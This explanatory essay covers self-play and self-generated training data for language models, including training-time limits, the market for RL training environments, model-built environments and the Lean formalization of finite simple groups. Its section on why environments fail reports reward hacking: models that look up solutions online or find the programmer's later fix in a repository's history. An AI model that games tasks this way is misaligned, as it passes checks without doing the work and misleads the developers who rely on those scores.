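Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) tested this in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. Two players negotiate in English over how to divide a few objects, which are worth different amounts to each player. The researchers changed the scoring to make the game cooperative, competitive or something in between. They had a model play against itself, trained it on the higher-scoring conversations, and repeated the process. Its scores with its own copies rose to between 14 and 17 times their starting level. With human partners and opponents, its scores rose to between 2.5 and 6 times the original model's. The multiples are this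 large only because the original model did very badly, but the gains with people show that the model had not merely learned a code that only its copies could understand. The smaller gains with people fit the pattern in Hanabi, where agents also did best with their own copies.

*SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by self-play on simple zero-sum games, including a negotiation game, and found that the models also improved at mathematics and general reasoning. It did not test whether they negotiated better with people.

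Both experiments used games in which a program can add up the score. Most conversations have no agreed score, and a model used as the judge can reward replies that people wouldn't prefer. A copy of the model is also a poor stand-in for a person who is confused, offended or short of time. Researchers can prompt it to play such a person, but it will draw on what it has already learned about people, and checking whether its portrayal is accurate requires conversations with real people.

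## The human work and elapsed time that remain

Self-generated data can save a project a lot of human work without bringing its end date much closer. If the project still needs conversations with people, those can't go faster than the people reply, no matter how many computers a company buys. Money can buy more hours of human work and more computing, but it shortens the project only where people or machines can work in parallel.

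### Parallel attempts and successive rounds

The games or attempts within one round of training don't depend on one another, so they can run at the same time. AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games would have taken about 12 years if played one after another, assuming 200 moves each, but DeepMind ran them in three days. Language-model developers also run copies of their environments in parallel. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the Chinese developer of the Kimi models can run more than 10,000 at once.

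Rounds must run in sequence because each uses the model that the previous round produced. If DeepMind had started all 4.9 million games at once, the untrained network would have played them all, almost at random. Systems with a proposer and a solver can also have sequential steps within each round. In Explorer-Zero, Liu and colleagues freeze the solver while the proposer trains, then do the reverse.

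If a is the time one attempt takes, u is the time needed to update the model, and R is the number of rounds, the elapsed time is at least

T = R(a + u)

Suppose that a round has 512 attempts of six minutes each, followed by a four-minute update. One machine would need 51 hours for the attempts and 512 machines would need six minutes, but a 513th would have nothing to do. With 10,400 rounds, the number of steps in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, the run would take at least 72 days on any number of machines. (The minutes are invented.)

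Developers can loosen this limit by starting some attempts with a slightly outdated model or by running fewer, larger rounds. However, Anthony and colleagues found that larger rounds had a drawback in Hex.

Elapsed time becomes a greater limit as tasks get longer. If each attempt takes a day, 100 successive rounds take over three months. GIGAFLOW avoided this delay by simulating driving much faster than real time, but real crops and customers can't be sped up that way.

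### A twelve-month project

In a hypothetical example, a company wants an agent that handles insurance claims. Its staff spend 5 months writing tasks and 4 months building a simulated claims office, and then the agent trains for 3 months.

| Who does the work | Tasks | Environment | Training | Total months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write the tasks and build the environment | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 | – |
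| The model writes the tasks | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1.7 |
| The model also builds the environment | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

If a share f of the elapsed time disappears, the speed-up is 1/(1 − f). Task writing takes 5/12 of the time, so even a perfect proposer that works instantly can't make the project more than about 1.7 times as fast. Removing the environment work as well saves 4 of the remaining 7 months and makes the project 4 times as fast.

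The times in the table are for jobs done one after another. If the staff could write tasks and build the environment at the same time, the original project would take 8 months, and automating the tasks would shorten it by only one month, though the company would still save five months of staff work. Self-play may also lengthen the training, since the model has to produce tasks as well as attempt them. If training grew from 3 months to 5, the project with model-written tasks would take 9 months instead of 7.

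Explorer-Zero trained in AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps. According to Liu and colleagues, AppWorld's creators reported five months of human effort for data generation. That figure measures labour rather than elapsed time. Five people might have done the work in a month if they could divide it cleanly.

People don't have to repeat all of this work for each new model. Kourabi and Patel report that AI companies buy a copy of a website once and reuse it to train later models. A second claims agent could start training immediately in the environment built for the first, if the tasks were still hard enough for it.

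### The market for training environments

AI companies pay a lot for training material that they can't yet generate. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain cite this report in an Epoch AI newsletter and describe a mostly secretive market. They gathered information from 18 people at environment startups and AI companies.

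| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | up to $20,000, rarely |
| A copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |

A buyer who wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much. Even so, environments cost far less than computing. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. The $1 billion plan would be about 2.5% of that.

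More than 35 startups have formed to sell environments, according to Kourabi and Patel. Most have fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Older data-labelling companies also sell environments, AI companies build some themselves, and software companies probably help with environments for their own products. Engineers build the software, while lawyers, doctors and other specialists design the tasks, write expected solutions and set the grading criteria. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes the specialists' work as teaching and grading models, with no client.

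Mercor, which supplies such specialists, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. Qiezi (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, reports that about 91% of this came from companies that develop AI models, and that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. That comes to roughly $400 million in six months. In July, Mercor bought a startup that builds environments (SiliconANGLE, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026). Another sign of demand is the value of the data company AfterQuery, which was $300 million in April 2026 and reportedly $3.2 billion in September, according to TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*.

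These figures cover more than environments. The six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, which found no separate estimate for environments. Still, the figures give little support to the idea that self-generated data has made human work unnecessary. Such data may have made some of that work more valuable, because a model can practise thousands of times on a single task that an expert wrote.

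#### Why environments fail

Barber and Denain's interviewees most often worried about reward hacking. A model may search online for the solution or find the programmer's own fix in the repository's later history. One seller said that closing such loopholes takes "many many iterations". Careless construction is another common fault. One researcher complained that people ask a language model to copy a website and get a result too buggy to be useful.

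Setting the right difficulty for tasks is also hard. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If it never succeeds, the task may be impossible, and the seller may need another expert to check this by solving it without seeing the answer. Supervising experts is harder than finding them, and one researcher had trouble making sure that contractors weren't using language models to do the work.

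Even well-known tasks can be faulty. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems on which Self-play SWE-RL was tested. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that an audit of 138 of these problems found real faults in 82, or 59.4%. The share may be different among the other 362. AI companies have also begun to test whether purchased data improves their models, and to blacklist suppliers whose data is poor.

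Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that it makes sense to pay more for each task. Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so a faulty task wastes much more than its price. The cost of each sound task is

(price + computing) / share of tasks that are sound

Suppose 40% of $200 tasks and 90% of $2,000 tasks are sound, and computing costs $2,400 per task. A sound task then costs $6,500 from the cheap supplier and about $4,900 from the expensive one. But the expensive supplier costs less per sound task only if computing costs more than $1,240 per task. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, though a reader thought this ten to a hundred times too low. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in high prices. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how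 much human work a task needs.

### Environments built by models

Automation has gone furthest in programming. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a pipeline that turns programmers' past changes into tasks:

1. It starts with about 450,000 proposed changes from 30,000 public repositories, and keeps those that the project accepted, that describe a problem clearly, and that include tests.
2. A language model reads the repository's files and writes instructions for installing the software and running the tests.
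3. A program follows the instructions and runs the tests before and after the programmer's change. At least one test must fail before the change, every such test must pass after it, and tests that passed before must still pass.

This leaves 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original changes. A model installs the software that each project needs, which a person had to do in Self-play SWE-RL. Programmers had already written the code and tests for their own purposes, so the pipeline needs little new human work. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on a similar number of coding tasks from GitHub (24,667).

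GenEnv and SPADE go further by having a model write the environment itself as a runnable program. Liu and colleagues explain that both adjust the difficulty to the solver. SPADE does this by comparing the solver's performance with and without a hint, since a pass rate alone doesn't show whether a task is very hard or impossible. If the solver succeeds 10% of the time alone and 70% with the hint, the task is possible and the solver still has something to learn from it. There is no such gap if the task is trivial or so broken that no hint helps.

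A generated environment can still be unrealistic. A model might write a simulated insurance claims office that runs perfectly and has solvable tasks but handles disputed claims differently from any real insurer. The hint wouldn't reveal this, because the solver works only inside the simulation. Someone has to compare the simulation with a real claims office or let the agent try the real software.

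### The classification of finite simple groups

AI agents now also translate mathematics into a form that a computer can check. For AlphaProof, this translation took more computing than the training.

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

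The work was quick partly because the agents could divide it. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that the system split the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. In Lean, one agent can use a precisely stated theorem while another is still proving it. Rounds of self-play can't overlap in this way, because each round needs the model produced by the previous one.

Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel checked every logical step. The agents also found 34 notable places where the published record didn't hold up as written. The most serious was in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but that the proof relied on an assertion that has counterexamples. Axiom filled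 the gap with a new theorem, working with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the group theorists behind the original classification.

People still contributed a lot. The agents started with a published proof and a blueprint based on 139 papers and books, and Axiom credits 31 people. So the project is stronger evidence that agents can formalize mathematics quickly than that they could have decided what to formalize. Later provers could also train on its 2 million definitions and theorems, whereas people would once have had to write such training material.

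Checking doesn't always keep up with proof writing. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. AI-written Lean code needs tests like those the proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed, but by 12 November nobody had run them systematically on these papers, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog. The tests take much less work than writing the proofs, but people were now waiting for them.

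### What researchers expect to remain slow

In a July 2026 talk, Sutton repeated the case he and Silver had made for an "Era of Experience", in which agents learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Jin (2026) reports in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* that Sutton argued a model trained to behave like a person has no goal by which to judge its own behaviour. An agent that acts and receives rewards can correct itself, and its data grows with its ability. Sutton's examples, AlphaGo and AlphaProof, support the argument where rules or a proof checker can determine success, but they don't show how an agent would get a reliable reward for a good insurance decision.

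Silver has started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this approach. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion and aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Three of the six people it added as cofounders in September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. The company had no product in June, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). Investors clearly take the idea seriously, but there is little else yet to judge it by.

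Sutton doesn't think simulated experience is enough. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, he and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Whatever an agent has learned is therefore only an approximation, which it has to keep correcting as it acts. They have founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning in this way. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, describes the goal as an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts.

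In another July talk, Sutton criticised companies that build world models as low-level physics simulators. Hu (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* that Sutton wants a model to answer questions like "If I take this job, will I be happy?" Sutton acknowledged that his own design can't be built yet, and said human-level AI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

The big world hypothesis is no objection to self-play in Go, where the simulator contains the whole game, or to proofs in Lean, but it is a better objection to simulated driving, where Sisask and colleagues' cars learned habits that would fail on real roads. Cornelisse and colleagues corrected much of this with only half an hour of human driving, so a simulator that leaves out most of the world may still be good enough for many tasks when combined with a small amount of real data.

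Learning only from the world would also take longer. A thousand agents working for a day together collect nearly three years of experience, but none of them sees a consequence that takes more than a day to appear. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, instead expects robots to first imitate people on a large scale, then practise with reinforcement learning in conventional simulators built from real data.

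Kourabi and Patel expect models to take over more of the building. They see "significant upside" in having models write the rubrics used to grade other models, and expect the quality of these rubrics to improve, although AI companies still mostly buy rubrics from people. The people Barber and Denain interviewed were more concerned with quality control, which one seller called the main bottleneck. A reader of Redwood Research's blog doubted that an environment could capture long jobs with real people, and asked whether training for a month-long job would need an environment that lasts a month. It often wouldn't, because a model reads and writes much faster than a person, but it would if the job involved waiting for other people.

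The twelve-month project shows what is at stake in this disagreement. Suppose that a model builds the claims office in a day, but people need v months to check it before training starts. The speed-up is then about

12 / (3 + v)

With no checking, the speed-up is 4. It falls to 3 if the check takes one month and to 1.7 if it takes four months, which is the same speed-up as when people built the environment by hand. Programs that check their own tests, as in SWE-rebench, bring the checking time v close to zero for some software. In medicine, checking can take longer than all the other steps together. A model might write a simulator of a five-year drug trial in an afternoon, but checking its predictions could take five years.
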